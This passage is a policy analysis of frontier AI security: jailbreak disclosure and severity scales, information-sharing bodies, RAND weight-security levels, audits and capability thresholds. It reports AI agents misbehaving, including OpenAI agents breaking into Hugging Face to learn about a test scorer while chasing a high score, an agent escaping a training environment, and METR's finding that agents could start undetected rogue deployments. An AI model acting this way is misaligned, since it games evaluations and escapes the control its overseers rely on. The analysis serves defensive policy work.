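### Project Glasswing and the Fable 5 jailbreak

Anthropic runs a separate programme, Project Glasswing, which Meserole described to Congress as a way for trusted security specialists to use advanced AI to find and repair software flaws more quickly. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google (Quartz, 2026). All three develop competing models, but they also run software and cloud services that much of the economy depends on, so they gain if someone finds the flaws before an attacker does. OpenAI has a comparable programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

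Glasswing covers flaws in software generally, while the Forum's agreement covers attacks on AI models and dangers that arise from them. Anthropic could also start Glasswing without the consent of five other companies. But the partners rely on a competitor for part of their defence, and they can suddenly lose access to its model.

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 led to a jailbreak incident in June 2026. Fable 5 is a restricted version of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Within days of the release, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and had apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model,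 and Anthropic withdrew it from public use altogether.

Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the Forum's agreement, which explicitly allows members to share information about jailbreaks. Whether Amazon also used the Forum's channel is not public. Even with a quick warning, the companies and the government would have had no common way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic made this point when it proposed a severity scale, which it hoped would let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak in the same terms. Quartz reported that Anthropic was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

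By late November the Forum had released a closely related scale, and it is taking public comments on it until 21 December. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score a jailbreak on the new ability it unlocks, the range of tasks it covers, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easy it is to discover. A company could then fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. Five of its members supplied statements of support, and Meta did not.

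A shared scale might also help researchers outside the companies who report jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he finds that companies listen but dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for repairs, and don't guarantee that they will act. A scale could settle some disputes about severity, but it wouldn't oblige companies to fix anything.

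### Proposals for an information-sharing centre

Many American industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, which collects warnings from companies in one sector and passes them on to the others in that sector. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI-related threats across critical infrastructure, the sectors such as energy and banking that a country can't do without.

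The objection to this version is that it serves organisations that use AI but leaves out those that build it. A bank could learn that criminals were manipulating customer-service models like its own, but a developer whose weights a foreign state had tried to steal would have no obvious place in the arrangement, because the government does not class AI development as a critical sector in its own right. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers an August report that recommends giving AI that status and making the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responsible for helping to protect models and data centres.

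Banerjee and Aarne want an AI-ISAC designed for developers. It would also come under the Department of Homeland Security, but its members would be frontier developers and national security agencies, which would share information with each other. A developer sees attempted attacks on its own systems, while an intelligence agency may know who the attackers are and what they plan to do next. The Forum can't provide intelligence agencies' information because none of its members is a government.

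*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among ways to improve AI security, after a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. It called for dedicated, trusted systems linking labs, the rest of industry and government, which suggests that the participants didn't think existing channels were enough.

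Meserole advised Congress against creating entirely new channels, saying that building on trusted relationships would be quicker. He noted that many developers already deal directly with CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. Meserole heads an existing channel, so he has an interest in this answer, but he is probably right about speed, since a new body would have to earn the companies' trust. His argument is weaker on coverage, because the Forum has six members and each developer's conversations with CAISI don't by themselves warn other developers.

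No AI-ISAC for frontier developers appears to have opened by early December 2026. The closest thing is a group the White House announced in July. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that it brings together developers and providers of essential services to share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, apparently about the same project, describes its aim as using AI to find and patch these vulnerabilities. Patching them could make software safer for everyone, but the group isn't a system for warning one lab about an attack on another.

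CISA, the agency with the most experience of this work, has been absent from the government's newest effort, the White House AI task force, as Geller noted in October in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). A month later, experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) says a task force meeting on 12 November covered standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share such information was then close to expiring.

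### Objections to voluntary sharing

A member could receive reports from the Forum without contributing any. If each of the six companies sends one useful report, each receives five in return, but a company that sends none also receives five. The commitment to fund the Forum for three years doesn't change this, because a company can pay its share and still send no reports. With only six members, the companies can notice when one of them never contributes, provided they can see who sent what. This check will weaken if the Forum admits many more members. Companies could easily meet a required minimum number of reports by sending trivial ones, and the Forum already worries about sending its members too many low-value reports.

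Free riding is less of a problem when the developer sharing information benefits directly. A developer that helps its rivals block a distiller also keeps that distiller from getting material for a competing product. A developer that reports a flaw in its own safeguards gains much less, and it tells its competitors where its product is weak.

Leaks are a serious risk because a collection of working jailbreaks is a set of instructions for attacking the members' models. The Forum says its channel is secure and its scope narrow. Members could reduce the risk further by sending only what a recipient needs, such as the traces an attack leaves, without the full method. But a company often needs the working jailbreak to test whether its own model is vulnerable. Sharing the jailbreak seems worth the risk when an attack is already in use, because at least one attacker already has the method.

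The hardest objection to answer is that companies will share only harmless information. The July break-in at Hugging Face offers some evidence on this. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents only the day before announcing it publicly, so a private warning could hardly have arrived much sooner. Anthropic began searching its own tests after the announcement, but this does not necessarily mean that the private channel had failed.

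OpenAI could have shared the early signs that one of its teams noticed in late May, because the Forum's agreement covers dangerous forms of model autonomy. But the signs didn't even reach the right people inside the company. Under a voluntary agreement, a company can share only what it has recognised as important and is willing to admit. A reviewer with access to a member's internal incident records could compare them with its reports to the Forum and measure what it had held back. The Forum hasn't mentioned such a review in any of its published accounts.

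## What would a shared security standard have to say?

A shared security standard has to specify which developers and systems it covers, which attackers they must be able to resist, what protections are required and what developers must report. Two existing documents cover some of this. RAND, an American research organisation, published a five-step scale of protection for model weights in 2024, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) includes a list of security measures. RAND also studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce their security rules, and concluded that written requirements need to be backed by capable leadership, compliance checks and a means of enforcement.

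### Who and what the standard covers

The standard could cover any company that trains a sufficiently capable model, but capability is hard to measure in advance. EU law uses computing power as a substitute and presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a number the company can estimate before it starts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out early on that this measure has a weakness, because developers can also improve a model by other methods, such as letting it reason for longer before it answers. The EU Code makes a sensible exception for any model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

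A standard that covers only the developer's own staff and buildings will miss some failures. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 through another company's software, and a misunderstanding with a contractor left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet. The standard therefore has to make the developer responsible for its contractors and data-centre operators too. It also has to apply during training and testing, because a model can be stolen or cause harm long before it goes on sale.

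Weights are files, so a company can count the copies and restrict access to them. The methods used to make weights are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Someone can reveal a method in a short conversation, and isolating a data centre does not stop a researcher from taking an idea to a new job. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to obtain such knowledge and proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting it.

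An attacker might also change how the model behaves instead of stealing its weights, for example by making it plant flaws in customers' software. Banerjee and Aarne note that nobody has produced an equivalent of RAND's scale for this kind of tampering. They recommend checking the training data, testing the finished model and monitoring it in use, because poisoned data may leave no obvious trace in the model.

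### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scale. The report identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated which of them each kind of attacker could carry out, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-authored the report. A company reaches a level if it would probably stop the attackers described at that level. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

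| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software updates, strong passwords, basic limits on access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Multi-factor login, monitoring, encrypted weights |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, a programme against insider threats |
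| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware that protects weights while in use, isolated storage, close checks on suppliers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, physical limits on outgoing data, purpose-built hardware |

The attacker's budget rises tenfold from SL1 to SL2 and from SL3 to SL4, but a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3 and from SL4 to SL5.

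The scale gives developers and governments a common way to talk about attackers, but it needs more work before anyone could enforce it. A company at SL3 will "likely" stop a criminal group, which one assessor might take to mean 60% of the time and another 95%. RAND also offered its lists of measures as preliminary benchmarks, and a company could adopt every measure on a list and still have a weakness that the list doesn't cover.

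### Efforts to specify SL5

In 2024 the RAND team judged that no company could yet reach SL5. The following year *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by team member Nevo, proposed a national effort to get there. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is working on the details with about 100 technical specialists, including security engineers from frontier labs, government experts and data-centre operators.

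The task force published its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) in March and updated it in June. The standard has 43 controls and is meant to make protection against the strongest states achievable by 2028 or 2029. It adapts the general catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US government's standards agency. FAI, a Washington think tank, had recommended building on the same catalogue, partly because ordinary data-centre standards seldom deal adequately with the electromagnetic signals that spies can read from equipment.

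Under the draft, weights stay in sealed enclaves on a network with no outside connection. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. A physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave should slow a thief down even if every other defence fails.

This first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because they take years to prepare. A company that waits until it needs a shielded data centre will get one too late, but building early may mean spending a great deal on protection that does not suit the models of 2029. The draft also requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted disks, and it does not resolve the difficult question of how labs could then train one model across several sites, as they may want to do.

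Government work is at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, compares AI data centres with older supercomputing centres and makes basic recommendations. The draft responds to the Trump administration's call for new standards for high-security AI data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

It is hard to say how close today's developers are to any of these levels, because none appears to have published an independent rating. The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk hosted by the testing organisation FAR.AI, said the answer was "not publicly stated anywhere" and offered a personal estimate. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its strongest protections were meant to stop criminal groups, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. That account, now more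 than a year old, would put Anthropic at roughly SL3 at best. The task force's target date suggests that people who work on the problem don't expect anyone to reach SL5 before 2028.

### The EU Code and the field-wide agenda

Under the EU Code, each developer names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final text left that out. This gave developers more room to set their own goal and made it harder to show that a developer had aimed too low.

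The Code is more specific about measures. A developer has to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt those weights, and set up alerts for when they are copied to devices it doesn't manage. It has to review who has access at least every six months and run background checks on people who could obtain the weights. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

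The July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues ranks the work that the field still has to do. Comparing it with the Code shows which requirements a standard could impose now and which would have to wait.

| | EU Code | Field-wide agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Insiders and non-state outsiders at a minimum | Puts deterring theft and sabotage by states first in importance |
| Weights | Register of copies, encryption, restricted access | Ranks hardware protection for weights in use fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant storage module eighth |
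| AI agents | Isolated environments around models | Ranks permission systems for agents third in importance |
| Testing | Outside reviews and simulated attacks | Ranks specifications for top-level simulated attacks second for cost-effectiveness |

A developer can buy most of what the Code lists. The tamper-resistant module still needs to be designed, and so do the agenda's methods for proving mathematically that a system cannot take certain dangerous actions. A standard could require encryption immediately, but for these newer ideas it could at most require developers to help pay for the research.

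The agenda's high ranking for simulated attacks deserves some caution because three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and the firm's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. The paper discloses this, and RAND had reviewers without a financial interest look for signs of bias. The recommendation also makes sense whoever benefits, since a standard that relies on simulated attacks has to define how strong they should be.

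### One requirement written three ways

Almost any security standard would limit who can copy a model's weights. That rule could take the form of a principle, an outcome or a prescribed measure. The wording and numbers below are illustrative.

| | Possible wording | Clarity | Flexibility | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Only people and systems that need to copy model weights may be able to do so. | Low, because "need" is open to argument | High, since it suits any company and survives changes in technology | Low, because the inspector has to judge the company's reasons |
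| Outcome | Ten professional attackers with $1 million, six months and one employee's login must fail to obtain a usable copy. | High about the goal, but it gives no guidance on how to reach it | High, since any defence that works is acceptable | Moderate, because the test is expensive and passing it is only partial evidence |
| Prescribed measure | No more than 20 named employees may copy weights. Two must approve each copy. The link out of the storage system may carry no more than one megabit per second. | High | Low, since the numbers may not suit every company and will age | High, because an inspector can count names, read logs and measure the link |

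The principle is the easiest part for rivals to agree on, largely because it settles so little. For example, a lab where 500 people can copy the weights could argue that all 500 need that access.

A standard that tests the outcome comes closest to what everyone wants, but a company can pass by luck. If a real attacker would succeed one time in ten, there is a 59 per cent chance that five equally good test teams would all fail and the company would look secure. The test also has to resemble the attack the company will face, and nobody knows exactly what that will be.

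An inspector can determine whether a company follows the prescribed measure, but the measure may address a slightly different problem from the intended one. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief using the whole one-megabit-per-second link would need about 185 days to send them out. Compressing them to a quarter of their size would cut that to 46 days, and the company would still be following the rule. The limit could also make a popular product unusable, because the link could carry only about 20,000 words of answers per second. The rule about 20 employees has a gap too, because it doesn't count AI agents that work with an employee's permissions.

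The EU Code mixes these approaches by giving an objective, a default measure and permission to substitute another measure. That seems a good pattern for a shared standard. Small companies can follow the default without designing their own defences, and a company with an unusual setup can use an alternative if it shows that the alternative works. Two-person approval could be a firm requirement, since it takes little effort and is unlikely to go out of date. The limit on outgoing data would work better if it were stated as an outcome, such as making theft take longer than the company needs to detect it.

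### Why the threat changes quickly

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks to see whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no weaknesses planted by its designers. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

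GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that specialists had spent five months building the network. AISI had expected the network to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

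The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A frontier lab should also be much better protected than the fictional research company in the test. In a separate set of tests, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model had a 39 per cent success rate on hard hacking challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category.

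Even so, the result undermines the assumption in RAND's scale that skilled attacks need skilled people and a lot of money. The fastest Zero Energy attack cost a twentieth of the budget RAND assumes for an amateur. Few amateurs can get an Astra model without safeguards today, but anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and use the model for the next theft. Nevo had warned in the 2025 proposal that AI would make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous.

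Estimates of the pace have also changed quickly. gentic.news reports that AISI put the doubling time for AI's cyber capability at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months by February 2026. Between annual revisions of a standard, capability would grow almost threefold at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one.

A standard could keep up with improving models better if its simulated attackers had to use the strongest model available, with safeguards off. The test would then get harder as models improved, without anyone rewriting the rule. But a company that passed might fail five months later without having changed anything, and it can't rebuild a data centre in that time. The standard would need to allow time for repairs, perhaps with tighter limits on access to the weights until the repairs were finished. Defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses before attackers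 do, which would make repairs faster.

### A company's own agents

The developer's own agents are likely to be the first to have a new model's full hacking ability, because the company runs the model internally before release, sometimes with safeguards off for testing. They may also have an employee's access to code and computers. RAND's table treats insiders as people who might steal weights. But a thousand agents can work together day and night, and they may cause damage without taking any weights. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn about a test scorer. That break-in would not have counted as a failure under a standard that covered only stolen weights.

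Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, among those who might tamper with a model. The EU Code likewise treats theft or sabotage by a model as an insider threat. The field-wide agenda goes further and recommends research on agents that attack the computers they run on. Gekker and colleagues rank this research fifth for cost-effectiveness.

Labs need these precautions even when their models are better behaved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised tasks. But in September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Better behaviour makes an agent less likely to try to escape,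 but a lab running thousands of agents still has to plan for an attempt.

A useful standard would require labs to give each agent only the permissions its task needs and to block unapproved outside connections. The agent should be unable to alter the records used to monitor it, and someone on duty should have the authority to stop it without first finding out why it misbehaved. These rules would slow research, because agents are most useful when they can try things without asking. A lab that adopted them on its own would lose some ground to its rivals, so the rules are good candidates for a shared standard.

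### What a developer must report

A reporting rule has to specify which events must be reported, to whom, and when the deadline starts to run. Under the EU Code, a developer must make an initial report to the authorities within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights by the model itself. OpenAI could have met that deadline in July, but the early signs in May would not have started the five-day period, because the company hadn't understood them.

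A standard could address this by requiring developers to record smaller events internally and pass them to someone empowered to investigate. It could list a few that need little interpretation, such as an agent reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated machine, a copy of the weights that isn't listed in the register, or a monitor that someone has switched off. Developers would have to report only confirmed breaches to an authority. An inspector could later read the internal record to see whether the developer had ignored a warning.

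Developers should also have to report which requirements they don't yet meet and when they expect to meet them. Otherwise, a company can truthfully say that it follows a standard while exempting its most valuable model from the hardest part.

### When stricter requirements should begin

Requiring SL5 for every model would waste money, so a graded standard needs a threshold at which a developer must move to the next level. A recent dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how hard such a threshold is to choose. The two companies disagree about limits on how capable models may become, but the same capability measurements could be used in a security standard to determine how much protection a model needs.

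On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability given to the correct token at position *i*:

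perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because the formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

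*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Equivalently, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. That looks like a small change for such a large difference in what the models can do.

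On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* turned the idea into a proposal for the industry. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could relax those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity and said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin noted, the proposal didn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

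Perplexity has two advantages. Models keep reaching the top of other tests, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a good guide to progress. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of computing power misses, as a METR employee pointed out in comments collected by thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

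Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning after pretraining. A developer can change its score by adjusting the training or the format of the test. And a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous.

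Kaplan's figures are strong evidence of the first drawback. This table combines OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose developers had agreed not to let loss fall below 0.89. That limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was much more capable.

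Perplexity can also mislead about pretraining itself. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate model doesn't always have the better perplexity, because perplexity depends on confidence as well as correctness. Suppose two models answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on every question, so it gets all ten right, and its perplexity is 1.67. The second gives the correct answer 0.99 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its perplexity is lower, and therefore better, at 1.11.

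Comparing loss between companies is even harder, because their models divide text into tokens differently. If two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total negative log probability of 100, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 and the one that splits it into 80 has a loss of 1.25. Developers could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would also have to use the same text. Each developer now measures loss on its own private code, so only the rates at which Kaplan's and OpenAI's figures fall can be compared.

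The worry about reinforcement learning is more speculative, but the July incident gives it some weight, since OpenAI's agents were pursuing a high score. Kaplan would rather track several things together, which oaoage lists as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Several measures would be harder to game than a single number, but they would give rivals more to disagree about. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the labs.

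A cruder threshold may be good enough for security. A limit that stops development has to be accurate, because a mistake could delay a company by months. If a threshold only triggers stronger protection, a false alarm just means that a model is protected more than it needs to be. Loss is also available as soon as pretraining ends, when the weights may already be worth stealing. A standard could require the next security level once a model's loss falls below 0.89 or its capability index rises above 145, a rule that would have applied to both GPT-4.5 and o3. But OpenAI calculates the loss on code that nobody else can see, and Anthropic calculates the index, so the companies would need a common test before either could reasonably accept the other's numbers.

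## How could outsiders check that a developer meets a standard?

Outsiders can compare what a developer publishes with what it has promised, or they can send in auditors to see confidential records and test the defences. Researchers have mostly relied on published information because they can use it without anyone's permission. They have found that AI companies often give no evidence of keeping their promises. But published evidence is a poor guide to security, since a well-protected company has good reason to keep its defences secret.

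### What became of earlier promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including promises to protect unreleased model weights and to share information about risks. Apple signed up in 2024. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later tried to check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and answered them using what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

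The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues give it as 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their detailed results. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which scored zero in the first and 100 per cent in the second. In both, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of the signatories hardly develop models, so this commitment never suited them very well.

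The average score for information sharing was 53 per cent, but this is inflated because every company earned one of the four available points just by belonging to a consortium run by the US government. The average on the other three questions was about 38 per cent, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

Many developers have since published safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle severe risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54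 per cent, so most developers could improve a great deal by borrowing from their peers' frameworks.

Most of the frameworks use vague phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and no auditor could show that a company had broken a promise to consider something. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. This makes the problem worse in one respect, because a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

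Both studies score what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A lab might get the point for publishing a paragraph about a feeble programme against insider theft, while a lab with an excellent but secret one would get no credit. Wang and colleagues accept that some secrecy is justified, but note that for each of their weight-security questions at least one company had disclosed something, so the others could probably say more without helping a thief. That is a fair argument for disclosing that a programme exists, but it doesn't help an outsider find out whether the programme works, and a company could hardly publish enough detail to prove that it does.

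### How a security audit would run

An auditor can examine evidence that a company can't publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how audits of AI developers could work, drawing on financial auditing, aviation safety and commercial security testing. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies and would presumably get more work if the paper's proposals were adopted.

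An audit would begin with a contract between the lab and the auditor that sets its scope, including which models, buildings and contractors it covers. If a lab protects its public service well but leaves its training machines exposed, an accurate audit of the public service alone could give a false impression of the company's security. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to consider the company as a whole and to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

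The auditor needs to see the list of people who can copy model weights, the records of copies and approvals, and reports of past incidents. To keep this material from leaking, the auditor's staff could work at the lab or on computers that the lab monitors. If the lab refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

The auditor would first compare the official list with the permissions on the lab's systems, trace a sample of copies back to their approvals, and ask employees whether the second approver actually reviews each request. Security specialists would then try to get around the rule, for example by using one employee's login to make a copy that nobody else has approved.

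An auditor's chance of finding violations depends on the size of the sample. Suppose the lab copied its weights 400 times last year and eight of those copies had no genuine second approval. An auditor who examines 50 copies at random has a 34 per cent chance of missing all eight. Examining 150 copies reduces that to about 2 per cent, but takes three times as long.

The auditor would show the developer a draft of the report so that the developer could correct factual errors. The developer could put its objections on record but could not rewrite the conclusions. Its board and senior executives, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary of the scope, the conclusions and the auditor's confidence in them, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

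An audit can go out of date within days if the lab moves its model weights to a new data centre. Brundage and colleagues want each report to list the conditions its conclusions depend on, so that a certificate lapses or drops to a lower grade when those conditions change. Auditors could review things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, return after a major release or incident, and use automatic monitoring for settings that change daily.

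### How much confidence an audit can give

A random sample is good at catching carelessness, but it won't catch a lab that keeps a secret copy of its weights and leaves it out of the records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know which kinds of failure an auditor has tried to rule out. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor may still miss | Estimated cost |
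|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one AI system, plus a little confidential information | Differences between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal records, samples of logs, staff from several departments | Problems in areas outside the sample, and deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
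| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything at AAL-3, plus surprise inspections and physical tests of hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January, its contributors expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

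AAL-1 seems too weak for a security standard. It focuses on a particular AI system, which the auditor accesses mainly through an API, so it has much the same limitation as the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025. An AAL-2 auditor could have read internal records and interviewed staff, and so would have had a better chance of finding the weaknesses behind OpenAI's July incident. But the auditor would still have needed to include the right test environment in its sample.

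The two highest levels are designed to work even when a company is trying to deceive its auditors. Auditors can track how the lab uses all its computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and reliable records account for 90, a hidden training run could have used at most 10. Rewarding whistleblowers is simpler, since a secret project usually needs people who know about it. AAL-4, the highest level, would add several independent teams and technical proof that nobody had altered the records. The paper suggests that governments might one day need this much certainty to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

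### METR's pilot

METR has come closest to assessing several developers from the inside. In its first exercise, in February and March 2026 (*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*), its staff studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information such as how the companies used them (*Progress Report*, 2026). They looked at what the models could do, whether the models had harmful aims, and how well each company monitored them.

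METR's resulting report concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without people knowing. METR had identified a real danger and published the report before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but this did not stop the incident.

METR gave each company a private report and published one report on the industry, which runs to more than 300 pages, according to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy. This probably made it easier for four rivals to take part, but a customer who wants to know which company is safest learns less from an industry-wide report than from a published report on each.

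The pilot differed from a security audit in two ways. It dealt with the risk of losing control of AI agents and didn't set out to measure protection against spies or criminals. METR also estimated that risk without passing or failing any company, because there was no agreed standard to meet. A smaller project was closer to a security test. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

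METR lists a second risk assessment exercise from August to October 2026 and now names Amazon as a partner in its pilots, in addition to the original four companies. Participation is still voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can stay out.

### OpenAI's playbook for testers

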